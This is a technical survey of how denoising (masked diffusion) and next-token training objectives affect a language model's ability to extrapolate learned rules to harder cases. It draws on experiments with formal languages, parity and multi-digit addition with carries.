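# Denoising and next-token training objectives: generalization from easy tasks to hard ones

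## The training objectives and the meaning of rule extrapolation

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as a sequence of tokens. These may be words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a penalty called the loss, and the training objective defines what the loss measures. Most language models have an autoregressive objective, where the loss measures how badly the network predicts each token from the tokens before it. A smaller group has a denoising-style objective, where a program first damages the text by blanking out tokens or replacing them with random ones, and the loss measures how badly the network restores the original.

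Both denoising and next-token training can produce a model that adds numbers or solves puzzles like those it was trained on. It is much less clear whether both produce models that can apply a learned rule equally far beyond the training problems. The answer matters when people can label only the easy problems but need a model to solve the hard ones. A person can check a three-digit sum at a glance, a long proof only with great effort, and some work not at all. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the related safety concern: a model may do well on its training loss and still act unsafely when the inputs shift or human oversight fails. UK AISI also lists training for domains where people cannot easily supply labels as an open problem.

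### Three objectives on one sequence

Take the five tokens `3 + 4 = 7` and write them $x_1$ to $x_L$, with $L = 5$. The autoregressive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to the correct token. The penalty is zero when that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. On the example the network makes five predictions: `3` from nothing, `+` from `3`, `4` from `3 +`, `=` from `3 + 4`, and `7` from `3 + 4 =`. Only the last calls for addition. Nothing in `3 +` determines the second number, so the most the network can learn at that point is how often each digit turns up.

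Masked language modelling hides some tokens and leaves the rest visible on both sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x}).$$

Here $M$ is a random set of positions, $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random choices. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the Google model of that name this way, with 15 percent of positions in $M$. Fifteen percent of five tokens is less than one, so suppose we mask one token at a time. This again gives five predictions, but each now uses four visible tokens. Recovering `4` from `3 + _ = 7` is subtraction, and recovering `+` from `3 _ 4 = 7` requires finding the operation that fits. BERT's training put the mask symbol in only 80 percent of the chosen positions. It put a random token in another 10 percent and left the true token in the last 10 percent,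 because the mask symbol is absent from the text on which people later fine-tune the model.

A network with this training has had almost no practice at filling a mostly blank sequence, which makes it a poor writer. Masked diffusion repairs that by drawing a new masking rate for every training example, anywhere from none to all. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used the following loss for LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters:

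$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_t)\right].$$

Training draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then masks each token independently with probability $t$ to produce $x_t$. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is much like BERT's procedure; the main change is the random rate.

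The factor $1/t$ needs some explanation. At rate $t$ about $tL$ tokens are blank. Without the factor, a sequence with 80 percent of its tokens hidden would count four times as much as one with 20 percent hidden, merely because it poses more questions. Dividing by $t$ evens this out. Nie and colleagues also give an equivalent form that is easier to do by hand: pick a whole number $l$ from 1 to $L$, hide exactly $l$ tokens, and multiply each penalty by $L/l$. For the five-token sum this gives:

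| Tokens hidden ($l$) | Ways to choose them | Distinct predictions | Weight on each ($L/l$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

That makes 80 predictions. The top row holds the five from masked language modelling. The table also includes the five autoregressive predictions, one per row, from `7` given `3 + 4 =` at the top to `3` given nothing at the bottom. Together, these autoregressive predictions carry about 11 percent of the total weight, and in a ten-token sequence they would carry about 2 percent. Next-token training never gives practice on the other 75 predictions in the table. Some of them exercise the rule, such as predicting `3` from `_ + 4 = 7`, and some are almost useless, such as guessing a digit from a lone equals sign.

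With the factor in place, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text, so researchers can compare it with an autoregressive loss. Training doesn't require the factor, and *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops it to reduce the noise in the loss. Without it, the bottom row of the table counts five times as much as the top row. Two experiments that are both called masked diffusion can therefore differ a good deal in how much they train the model on nearly complete sequences, where the rule determines the answer.

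### Training on every prediction order

Suppose a network fills a blank sequence one token at a time in a random order, say `=`, then `7`, `3`, `+` and `4`, predicting each token from those already in place. The masked diffusion loss equals the total penalty for these predictions, averaged over all possible orders. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) proved this equivalence in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* for a corruption process that ends with every token masked. They rewrote the diffusion loss as an integral over the masking rate and solved it exactly. A diffusion model normally also receives the "time", meaning how far the corruption has gone. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* that neither training nor generation needs it.

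Five tokens have 120 orders and therefore 600 prediction steps. If the network's output does not depend on the order in which the visible tokens were revealed, these reduce to the 80 distinct predictions in the table. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the general count as $L \cdot 2^{L-1}$, compared with $L$ for left-to-right training. For a sequence of 100 tokens, that is roughly $6 \times 10^{31}$ predictions. Training covers only a tiny fraction of them, so the network has to rely on whatever they have in common.

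Training in many orders might help with harder problems, because a network that has had to apply a rule in several directions may depend less on shortcuts that work in only one. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar for logic puzzles, though they also prove that for some simple kinds of data, no efficient algorithm can make many of the masked predictions. On ordinary text, the extra orders make learning harder. Kim and colleagues trained Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on text in shuffled order, and the fit worsened as the shuffle moved further from left-to-right. Xue and colleagues held the architecture fixed and found that any-order training learned more slowly at first than left-to-right training. When they gave 10 percent of the training examples in left-to-right order, even the any-order loss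 improved. These results concern fit to ordinary text, so they don't settle how any-order training affects performance on harder problems.

One theoretical point limits what the objective could possibly do. By the chain rule of probability, the uncertainty in a text is the same whichever order one reveals it in:

$$H(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} H(x_{\sigma(i)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(i-1)}) \quad \text{for every order } \sigma.$$

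Xue and colleagues note that the lowest achievable loss is the same for all orders. A perfect learner would learn the same distribution over texts under either objective. Any difference must come from how imperfect networks learn, or from what they do on inputs that were not in the training data.

The extra predictions can also disappear at the stage that uses human labels. When Nie and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of prompts and responses, they masked only the responses. With `3 + 4 =` as the prompt and `7` as the response, the only remaining prediction is the autoregressive one. A response of $m$ tokens gives $m \cdot 2^{m-1}$ predictions, but none involves recovering the question from its answer. If running the rule backwards is what helps, it matters whether an experiment also masks the prompt.

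Masking is one of several ways to corrupt text. In uniform-noise diffusion, which Kuleshov and colleagues call uniform-state diffusion, the program replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, and the network learns to turn a random string into a plausible one. The model can revise its earlier mistakes, whereas plain masked diffusion leaves a token alone once it has filled it in. BERT's training also included a small amount of random replacement. Continuous diffusion maps tokens to points in a continuous space and adds Gaussian noise there, as image generators do with pixels. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models usually train faster and fit text better, while uniform noise supports faster generation and easier steering. Google's Gemma Diffusion uses uniform noise. The any-order equivalence above applies to masking and does not automatically extend to uniform-noise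 or continuous diffusion.

### Decoding order

A masked diffusion model generates text by predicting every blank at once, keeping some of the predictions, and repeating until no blanks remain. The order in which it fills the positions is called the decoding order. The theory calls for a random order, but most systems use confidence decoding, which first fills the position where the model gives its top token the highest probability. A model of single-digit sums that starts from five blanks would presumably place `+` and `=` first, since they never vary, and then the digits. Kim and colleagues also tried ranking positions by the gap between the two most probable tokens, because even when the top token has a high probability, the second can be almost as probable. On Sudoku, changing only the decoding order took one of their trained networks from solving very few puzzles to solving most of them.

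The number of steps matters as well, because the model chooses the tokens within a step independently of each other. A model that fills in two digits at once can therefore produce `3 + 4 = 9` even if each digit was reasonable on its own. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", a blend of "she sells" and "they sell".

### What else changes with the objective

Off-the-shelf autoregressive and diffusion models differ in much more than their training objective, so comparing them on hard problems does not isolate the effect of the objective.

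Autoregressive and masked diffusion models usually differ in attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer passes information between positions. Autoregressive models use causal attention, where each position draws only on earlier ones, and masked diffusion models use full attention in both directions. Xue and colleagues trained any-order models with each type on the same objective, and the causal ones fitted text worse. The gap closed when they averaged the causal model's predictions over several orderings of the visible tokens. This suggests that the gap arose because predictions with causal attention depend on the order of the context, so the network has far more cases to learn (by their formula, 325 for five tokens, compared with 80 for full attention). If an experiment changes the objective and the attention type together, researchers could easily attribute the effect of one to the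 other.

The objectives also differ in how many tokens contribute to the loss in each pass over the data. Next-token training computes a loss on almost every token, masked diffusion on half of them on average, and masked language modelling on about 15 to 25 percent. The number of passes can also affect which objective performs better. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The autoregressive models reached their best loss after 50 passes and the diffusion models after 500. Two experimenters running the same code could therefore report opposite winners if one stopped both models at 50 passes and the other at 500. This matters for experiments on puzzles and arithmetic, which often use small training sets and usually make many passes over them.

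At test time, an autoregressive model runs once per token it writes, and it gets extra computation mainly by writing out its reasoning. A diffusion model runs for as many steps as its user chooses. Kuleshov and colleagues describe a diffusion model that can blank out and redo its own tokens. Its score on a measure of text quality improved from 0.40 to 0.66 when the number of steps rose from 1,024 to 4,096. If a diffusion model does better on a hard problem, the extra computation may be the cause.

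Answer length is a less obvious confound when comparing the two objectives. A basic masked diffusion model needs the number of blanks set in advance. If an experimenter supplies exactly as many blanks as the correct answer has digits, the model is given the answer's length, which an autoregressive model has to predict. LLaDA mostly avoids this problem by training on padded responses, so that the model can mark where its answer ends.

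The scoring method can affect how masked diffusion compares with autoregressive models. Researchers often say that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much training compute to fit text equally well. Wang and colleagues measured a ratio of 17.8 with the usual bound, which averages over random decoding orders. The ratio fell to 12.8 when they scored the same trained networks under confidence decoding, the order used in practice. Other errors have favored masked diffusion. Zheng and colleagues traced some of its misleadingly good results to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, which made the generated text less varied and so improved its score on a common measure of quality.

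Large released models differ in more than their training objective. LLaDA's developers compared it with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, but LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and LLaMA3 on 15 trillion. Gemma Diffusion and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion started from the weights of autoregressive models, so their abilities come from both objectives, and how much each contributed is unknown.

Researchers therefore need matched comparisons, which change the objective but hold data, model size and training budget fixed. Prabhudesai and colleagues come close to this. Their two model families share an architecture, a data pipeline and training settings, and differ only in what the network predicts and in the direction of attention. However, the settings came from earlier work on autoregressive models, which may have slightly favoured that side. Controlled head-to-head comparisons are scarce, according to *Autoregressive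 vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which trained one Transformer of each kind on the same data, compute budget and hardware. To isolate the effect of the objective, an experimenter would also have to keep attention the same, as Xue and colleagues did, and try several decoding orders and training lengths.

### What makes a test harder

The usual check on a trained model is held-out accuracy, which measures performance on new cases drawn in the same way as the training cases. This in-distribution test shows that the model has not merely memorised its examples, but it shows little about how the model performs on harder ones. A test is out-of-distribution when its cases could not occur in training or were vanishingly rare. There are at least four ways to build an out-of-distribution test that is harder in an interesting sense.

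| What changes | Training cases | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Length | sums of up to five digits | a sum of ten digits |
| Depth of dependency | five-digit sums where a carry travels one column | 19999 + 00001 |
| New combination | "jump left", "jump twice", "walk left" | "walk twice" |
| Broken rule | ab, aabb, aaabbb | a string that begins bbaab |

A problem can have deeper dependencies without being longer. The sum 19999 + 00001 is no longer than the training cases, but its leading digit depends on a carry that starts in the last column and passes through every column between. Similarly, a hard Sudoku has the same 81 cells as an easy one but needs a longer chain of deductions. Longer inputs usually have deeper dependencies, but they also put tokens at positions where the network has had no training. A model that has learned the rule can fail a length test because of those untrained positions.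 The new-combination test keeps length and depth roughly constant and measures whether the model can combine parts it has seen only separately.

In all three tests, the rule determines a correct answer even when no training example does. Rule extrapolation, in the broad sense, means applying a learned rule to cases outside the training range.

The last row covers the narrow sense, which is the original one. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for artificial languages in which every valid string obeys two rules. In its main example, a and b occur equally often, and every a comes before every b. The prompt bbaab already breaks the order rule, and no continuation can fix that. A model that adds one more a still satisfies the rule about equal numbers, and so has extrapolated it.

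Unusually, the training data in this case do not determine the right continuation. Every training string obeyed both rules, so a model that stops following the counting rule once the order rule is broken is just as consistent with its training as one that keeps following it. Mészáros and colleagues concede that they lack a basic reason for calling the second behaviour rational. They try to supply one by arguing that a reasoner that prefers the simplest explanation of its data would keep to simple rules in cases the data do not cover. Success in the narrow sense is therefore evidence about a model's built-in preferences. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether a model that succeeds in this sense will also add longer numbers correctly.

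Low loss is a weak guide to generalization in both senses. A prompt like bbaab has zero probability in the training data, so neither training loss nor held-out loss reflects what a model does with it. Two networks can have losses that match to several decimal places on ordinary strings and still respond differently to such a prompt. Mészáros and colleagues used these prompts to compare architectures, including Transformers and older recurrent networks, all trained with the next-token objective.

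## Formal languages and parity

A formal language is a set of strings that obey exact rules, such as all properly nested sequences of brackets. Formal languages suit tests of rule extrapolation because a short program can check whether a string obeys the rules, and experimenters know which strings the training data could not have contained. Mészáros and colleagues tested rule extrapolation in the narrow sense on six such languages, each with its own pair of rules.

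### Keeping one rule when the prompt breaks another

Their main example is the language $a^nb^n$, which consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. To complete the prompt bbaab with equal numbers of a's and b's, a model has to add one a and then stop. The researchers took the model's most probable token at each step until it produced an end marker.

For this language they tried all 256 prompts of eight letters. Only five of these, from aaaaaaaa to aaaabbbb, can be completed into a valid string. The other 251 were the out-of-distribution test. The table below gives the share of those 251 prompts on which three architectures followed the surviving rule. The LSTM is a recurrent network from the 1990s that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Mamba is a recent design that also keeps a running state and doesn't use attention. "Chance" is the score of a model that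 gives every token the same probability.

| Language | Rule the prompt breaks | Rule to keep | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any mix of a and b | starts with b | even number of a's | 0.500 | 0.862 | 0.591 | 0.445 |
| $b^na^{2m}$ | b's before a's | even number of a's | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.067 |
| $a^nb^n$ | a's before b's | as many a's as b's | 0.154 | 0.376 | 0.296 | 0.657 |
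| nested brackets | round brackets pair and nest | square brackets pair and nest | 0.127 | 0.543 | 0.644 | 0.980 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | a's, then b's, then c's | equal numbers of all three | 0.003 | 0.068 | 0.099 | 0.187 |
| paired brackets, nesting optional | round brackets pair | square brackets pair | 0.127 | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.980 |

No architecture did best on every language. The Transformer did well on all but the two languages that depend on parity (whether a count is odd or even), and the LSTM did best on those two.

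The Transformer mostly failed to learn the rule of the first parity language. It scored only 0.393 on prompts that broke no rule, so its 0.445 on extrapolation does not show that it learned the rule and failed to extend it. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.461, so some runs must have kept the rule nearly always and others almost never. Larger Transformers did no better. The test loss did not reveal these failures, since it was 0.277 for the Transformer and 0.276 for the LSTM. Parity affects the next-token loss only at points where a string might end, so a network can ignore it and still predict almost every token as well as possible.

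A linear model is a better baseline than chance for the scores on $a^nb^n$. Mészáros and colleagues trained one, which was too weak to learn any of the languages. On $a^nb^n$ it ended every prompt immediately and scored 0.275, because 69 of the 251 prompts already have four of each letter. Mamba's 0.296 is barely higher, and only the Transformer clearly did something that looks like balancing the letters. In a pilot study, 14 people followed the counting rule 41.5 percent of the time.

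The ranking is also somewhat sensitive to how tokens are chosen. When the researchers sampled tokens at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one, the LSTM came out ahead overall. They also reported the best accuracies they recorded, which makes every model look better. The training set for $a^nb^n$ held only 128 strings, which is every valid string of up to 256 letters, and the networks could train on it for up to 50,000 passes. A network could therefore get a perfect in-distribution score on this language by memorising the training strings.

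*Position* (2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, shows most directly that the loss does not determine this behaviour. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues trained three Transformers on $a^nb^n$. One had ordinary next-token training. The other two had an extra loss term, which taught one of them good completions of rule-breaking prompts and the other bad ones. All three reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on those prompts. The one with ordinary training followed the counting rule 43.7 percent of the time, averaged over 20 runs.

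### Why a model would prefer to keep the rule

Since the data leave the choice open, something else has to explain why the Transformer often keeps counting. Mészáros and colleagues adapted their ideal reasoner, which prefers simple explanations, from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data. Their version predicts the next token $x_n$ as

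$$p(x_n \mid \text{prompt}, D) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x_n \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad w_i \propto 2^{-K(p_i)}\, p_i(D).$$

Here $D$ is the training data, each $p_i$ is one computable way of continuing text, and $K(p_i)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. Each additional bit halves the starting weight of $p_i$. Any $p_i$ that fits $D$ badly then loses its weight, and the prediction for how the prompt continues is a weighted average of the predictions of the rest.

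In ordinary Solomonoff induction, enough data eventually overwhelm the starting weights. That can't happen here, because two explanations that agree on every valid string but differ on bbaab fit $D$ equally well however large $D$ becomes. Only the preference for short programs separates them. This reasoner is uncomputable, and the length of a program depends on the programming language, so the theory works better as a standard for judging behaviour than as a source of precise predictions.

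The supporting evidence comes from how a Transformer learned $a^nb^n$. It first gave high probability to all strings with the a's before the b's, whether or not the counts matched, and later only to those with equal counts. This fits a preference for simplicity, since order is the easier rule. But the test prompts break the order rule, so this preference doesn't explain why the model should still follow the counting rule on them.

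The shortest correct program may also fail to extrapolate. For example, suppose three programs complete valid prefixes of $a^nb^n$, each starting by subtracting the number of b's from the number of a's. The first prints b as long as the difference is above zero, lowering it each time. On bbaab the difference is −1, so this program prints nothing and leaves the letters unbalanced. The second prints b until the difference is exactly zero, so on bbaab it runs forever. Only the third program, which prints whichever letter is in short supply, adds the missing a, and it looks like the longest of the three. An undated research note, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, makes the general point that a program which meets its specification on valid inputs may do anything on invalid ones. It proposes sampling many correct programs in a tiny programming language to find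 out whether shorter ones extrapolate better, but gives no results.

### The missing experiment with masked training

No published study appears to have repeated these next-token experiments with masked or diffusion training. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) mentions a general lack of work that trains masked diffusion models on formal languages.

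There is little reason to expect masking to determine how a model handles bbaab. A masked training example is a valid string with some letters hidden, so its visible letters never have a b before an a, and the prompt is as far outside a masked model's training data as an autoregressive model's. Uniform-noise diffusion, which corrupts strings by replacing letters at random, does produce strings with letters out of order, and it trains the network to restore them. It is an open question whether that would help a model keep the counting rule on a prompt it isn't allowed to repair.

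The experimenter also has to decide how many blanks to put after the prompt. The prompt bbaab has a balanced completion with one blank, but not with two unless the model can fill a blank with padding. A network with access to the length of the whole string can also fill in $a^nb^n$ by position, putting a's in the first half and b's in the second, without counting. On bbaab plus one blank, this shortcut gives b, when the balanced completion is a.

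### Parity with and without masking

The closest evidence on masked training comes from a different parity task. Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, gave a small Transformer strings of 20 random bits, each +1 or −1, followed by a label equal to the product of six of the bits. The network has to discover which six. The task is hard to learn piecemeal because any five of the six bits predict the label no better than chance.

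When trained directly on the label, the network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training examples almost immediately, but its accuracy on new examples stayed at 50 percent, the level of chance, for a long time before rising to 100 percent. This delayed generalization is called grokking. With masked training, which hid random tokens anywhere in the 21-token sequence, accuracy on training and new examples rose almost together.

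Their explanation starts from which masks leave a solvable problem. Consider a smaller case with two secret bits, −1 and +1, whose label is therefore −1:

- If the mask hides only the label, the network can compute it from the two bits. If it hides only one secret bit, the network can recover that bit from the other bit and the label.
- If the mask hides the label and one secret bit, the remaining bit shows how the two are related, but not what either of them is.
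- If the mask hides only irrelevant bits, nothing in the sequence helps to predict them.

A mask is thus useful when it hides exactly one member of the group formed by the secret bits and the label. Huang and Mirzasoleiman call this the signal regime and everything else the noise regime. Under squared error, and leaving out some weights, the loss splits into

$$\mathcal{L} \approx P_S\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(f - f^*)^2\big] + P_N\,\mathbb{E}_N\big[f^2\big],$$

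where $f$ is the network's output, $f^*$ is the best achievable output, and $P_S$ and $P_N$ are the shares of signal and noise masks. The second term appears because the best guess for an unpredictable ±1 is zero. A network that has memorised its training strings will tend to give confident answers even where the visible tokens don't justify them, and this term penalises it for that.

The penalty also affects whether the network learns the rule at all. If the last layer adapts much faster than the layers below it and every mask is a signal mask, a large enough network can fit all its training targets with almost any internal features, just by adjusting the last layer. No gradient then remains to improve those features. Noise examples penalize arbitrary features, which keeps the lower layers learning. The proof covers only a simplified two-layer network without learned attention, but such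 a network also avoided grokking in practice.

The balance between the two regimes depends on the masking rate $t$. With $k$ secret bits,

$$P_S = (k+1)\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[t(1-t)^k\big].$$

For six secret bits and masking rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1, as in standard masked diffusion, this comes to 12.5 percent. Drawing rates from 0 to about 0.25 raises it to roughly 32 percent, close to the maximum for any range starting at 0. In the experiments, the ranges 0 to 0.2 and 0 to 0.3 learned fastest, while 0 to 0.1 and 0 to 0.4 were slower and erratic. The runs that avoided grokking therefore never masked most of the sequence. They were closer to masked language modelling with a low, varying masking rate than to training a model to generate a sequence from scratch.

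This result does not show that masked training beats *next-token* training, because the baseline computed a loss only on the label. A full next-token model would also be trained to predict each of the 20 random bits from the ones before it. Those bits can't be predicted, and Huang and Mirzasoleiman say that this is what makes noise examples useful. Next-token training might therefore get some of the same benefit, but they don't report a run that tests this. Unlike the baseline, masking also gives the network a new version of each string on every pass, trains the rule in seven directions instead of one, and sometimes hides irrelevant bits from a problem that remains solvable, which is strong evidence that those bits don't matter. A baseline that always predicts the label, but from inputs with a few bits randomly hidden, would help separate these effects from the penalty on noise.

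The experiment also doesn't test extrapolation, because the new examples are random 20-bit strings like the training ones, with the same six secret bits. It measures held-out accuracy, which reaches 100 percent with both kinds of training. Masking changed how long the network took to get there, which matters a lot to someone with a fixed training budget but doesn't tell us how the network would handle harder cases. One could test that by training only on strings with few −1s and testing on strings with many.

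Huang and Mirzasoleiman also applied the idea to language models with 8 billion parameters, comparing masking ranges with each other but not with next-token training. Pretraining with rates between 0.45 and 0.55 raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 34.2 to 43.0 percent. But the narrow range did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the models had to write out solutions. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 73.8 percent with the narrow range, 76.8 with the full range and 78.5 with rates between 0.5 and 1. They attribute this to the model learning to rely on the half of the solution it always sees. If they are right, the light masking that worked best on parity is a poor guide to training for multi-step problems.

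### What masked diffusion can compute in principle

Theorists have also studied what a masked diffusion model could do with ideal parameters. Filling in many tokens at once lets a model compute parity in fewer steps. To find the parity of eight bits, it can write down the parity of each pair, then combine the four results into two, and the two into one. This takes three rounds, while working from left to right takes about eight. Svete and Sabharwal prove that a similar approach works for all regular languages, the class that contains both parity languages in the table above. A masked diffusion model can determine whether a string of length $N$ belongs to a given regular language in about $\log N$ steps, if it has room to write down intermediate results. With a fixed number of steps, it can't do this for every regular language, because it is then no more powerful than a fixed-depth circuit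 of simple logic gates, and such circuits can't compute parity for inputs of every length.

These proofs rely on the model choosing which positions to fill first. If it fills them in random order and predicts each one perfectly, additional steps don't expand what it can compute. The final answer may come before any of the intermediate results in a random order, so the model must already be able to produce it in a single pass. In principle, much of what masked diffusion gains on such problems therefore depends on decoding order.

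The gain is also mainly in speed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, compared any-order generation with left-to-right generation when both produce one token per step and use the same type of Transformer. They proved that the left-to-right model, with a few more layers and a somewhat longer sequence, can reproduce the any-order process by writing down each token's position along with the token. They got a much larger effect by changing the available operations. Their modified diffusion model can delete tokens. It solves parity by repeatedly looking at the first two bits and deleting any zeros, or both bits if they are ones. After training on strings of length two, it was correct at every length they tested. Because the deletions turn a long problem into a series of short ones, the result is weak evidence about the denoising objective itself.

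Filling in several tokens per step also has a cost when a string must be right as a whole. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, define the sequence error rate as

$$\text{SER}(p) = 1 - \sum_{x \in \mathcal{L}} p(x),$$

the probability that a model $p$ generates a string outside the language $\mathcal{L}$. One bad token is enough, just as one wrong carry spoils a sum. They proved that for n-gram languages, where each token depends only on the few before it, masked diffusion can reach nearly the best possible perplexity (a measure of average fit per token) in a number of steps that doesn't grow with length. For a low sequence error rate, on the other hand, there are languages for which the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to length. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) objects that the step count in the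 favourable result can itself be far larger than the length of the text. It derives a different bound, in which the error grows with the statistical dependence between tokens and shrinks with the number of steps. Parity is about as bad as this can get, since a model that fills the last two members of the secret group in the same step gets the product wrong half the time.

Feng and colleagues also compared autoregressive and masked diffusion Transformers on formal languages. The models were the same size and were trained on the same 990,000 strings, drawn from n-gram languages and from hidden Markov models, which generate text from a sequence of unseen states. The diffusion models matched the autoregressive ones on perplexity after about 64 steps. The autoregressive models had a sequence error of zero, which the diffusion models had not reached even after 2,048 steps, four times the maximum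 string length. The models were generating ordinary strings from scratch, so the comparison does not test extrapolation, but it counts against any general claim that masked training teaches rules better.

The theorems about computing power do not show whether training will find the parameters they describe. Svete and Sabharwal assume a model that always chooses the right positions and fills them correctly. They treat learning to do this as a separate and probably hard problem, because their constructions use modular counting, which Transformers are known to have difficulty learning. Parity is the simplest case of modular counting. Huang and Mirzasoleiman's baseline, a Transformer trained on labels, could represent the parity rule from the start, since it eventually learned the rule, but for a long stretch of training it did no better than chance on new strings.

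## Adding numbers with more carries than in training

None of the experiments on formal languages or parity trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models on easy cases and then compared them on harder ones. Jeong and Park (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Training Induces Resampling-like Carry Representations in Addition*, did this with addition, where a problem's difficulty depends mostly on its carries. The sum 532467 + 217535 = 750002 shows how carries work, starting from the units:

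| Column | Digits | Digit sum | Carry in | Answer digit | Carry out | Effect on a carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 | generates one |
| Tens | 6 + 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | passes it on |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | passes it on |
| Thousands | 2 + 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | passes it on |
| Ten thousands | 3 + 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | stops it |
| Hundred thousands | 5 + 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | would stop one |

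Two digits that add up to 10 or more generate a carry whether or not one arrives from the right, and two digits that add up to 8 or less stop any carry that arrives. Only a digit sum of 9 passes an incoming carry on to the next column. The tens, hundreds and thousands columns here form a carry chain of length three. The ten-thousands column, which receives the carry at the end, is the head of the chain. If the second number ended in 1 instead of 5, the units column would generate no carry and the answer would be 749998, which differs from the original answer in five of its six digits.

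A sum can also have many carries but no chain. In 070707 + 050505 = 121212, three columns produce a carry, and each carry stops in the next column. Jeong and Park made their test harder by raising the number of carries, while Kim and No lengthened the chains in their experiments.

### Masked diffusion against next-token training

Jeong and Park trained one-layer Transformers to add pairs of six-digit numbers, using only sums with few carries, and tested them on sums with more than two carries. With the C2 training data, masked diffusion models did better than autoregressive models on the high-carry sums. With the resampled data, C2-Resampled, the gap largely closed.

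If every digit is random, about 62 percent of six-digit sums have more than two carries, so the test sums are out-of-distribution only because the experimenters kept them out of training. Leaving them out also limits how far a carry travels in the training data, because a carry can pass through at most one column in a sum with two or fewer carries. The test therefore combines two kinds of difficulty, more carries and carries that travel further, and a model could fail because of either.

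To explain the gap, Jeong and Park looked inside the networks. In each Transformer layer, attention leaves a vector (a list of numbers) at every position, and a small network called the MLP then transforms each vector separately. Both kinds of model used these parts in similar ways: attention gathered information about the digit sums, and the MLP made the answer digit easier to read off with a linear formula. What differed was the way the vectors represented the carry after the attention step. Jeong and Park measured this with linear alignment, the share of the vectors' variance that lies along the direction separating "carry" from "no carry". In symbols,

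$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u \cdot h)}{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(h_j)},$$

where $h$ is the vector after attention, $h_j$ are its components, and $u$ is a vector of length one pointing in the carry direction. When alignment is close to one, the vectors differ from each other mainly in whether there is a carry. When it is close to zero, the carry is a faint signal among much other variation. Masked diffusion training produced higher alignment.

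They then proved, for vectors that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, that higher alignment makes the carry decision less sensitive to small errors in the boundary between "carry" and "no carry". Suppose the vectors have ten dimensions, each with random variation of standard deviation 1, and the average "carry" and "no carry" vectors lie at equal distances on either side of the boundary. At a distance of 2, alignment is 36 percent and the model misclassifies about 2 percent of carries. At a distance of 4, alignment is 65 percent and it misclassifies almost none. If the boundary then shifts by 1.5 towards the "carry" side, the low-alignment model misclassifies 31 percent of carries and the high-alignment model 0.6 percent. This explains the results on addition only if extra carries affect a trained network much as a shifted boundary would, which the Gaussian model can't establish.

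Jeong and Park also froze everything up to the attention step and retrained the MLP. The models kept the same ranking by accuracy, so the advantage was already present in the attention output. The test doesn't show that alignment is the cause, because the output vectors could differ in other ways too. Showing that would require changing the alignment in a trained network while leaving the rest of its representation unchanged.

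### Data resampling as a rival explanation

Resampling changes how often each kind of example appears in training but not the loss function. If it nearly removes the gap between the two kinds of model, then masked diffusion has no unique ability to generalize to more carries, at least on this task. The phrase "resampling-like" in Jeong and Park's title also supports this conclusion, since it suggests that masked training affects the carry representation much as a different data mix would. For someone who has labels only for easy problems, a data mix is also much easier to change than an objective, and changing the proportions of the existing easy examples requires no new labels.

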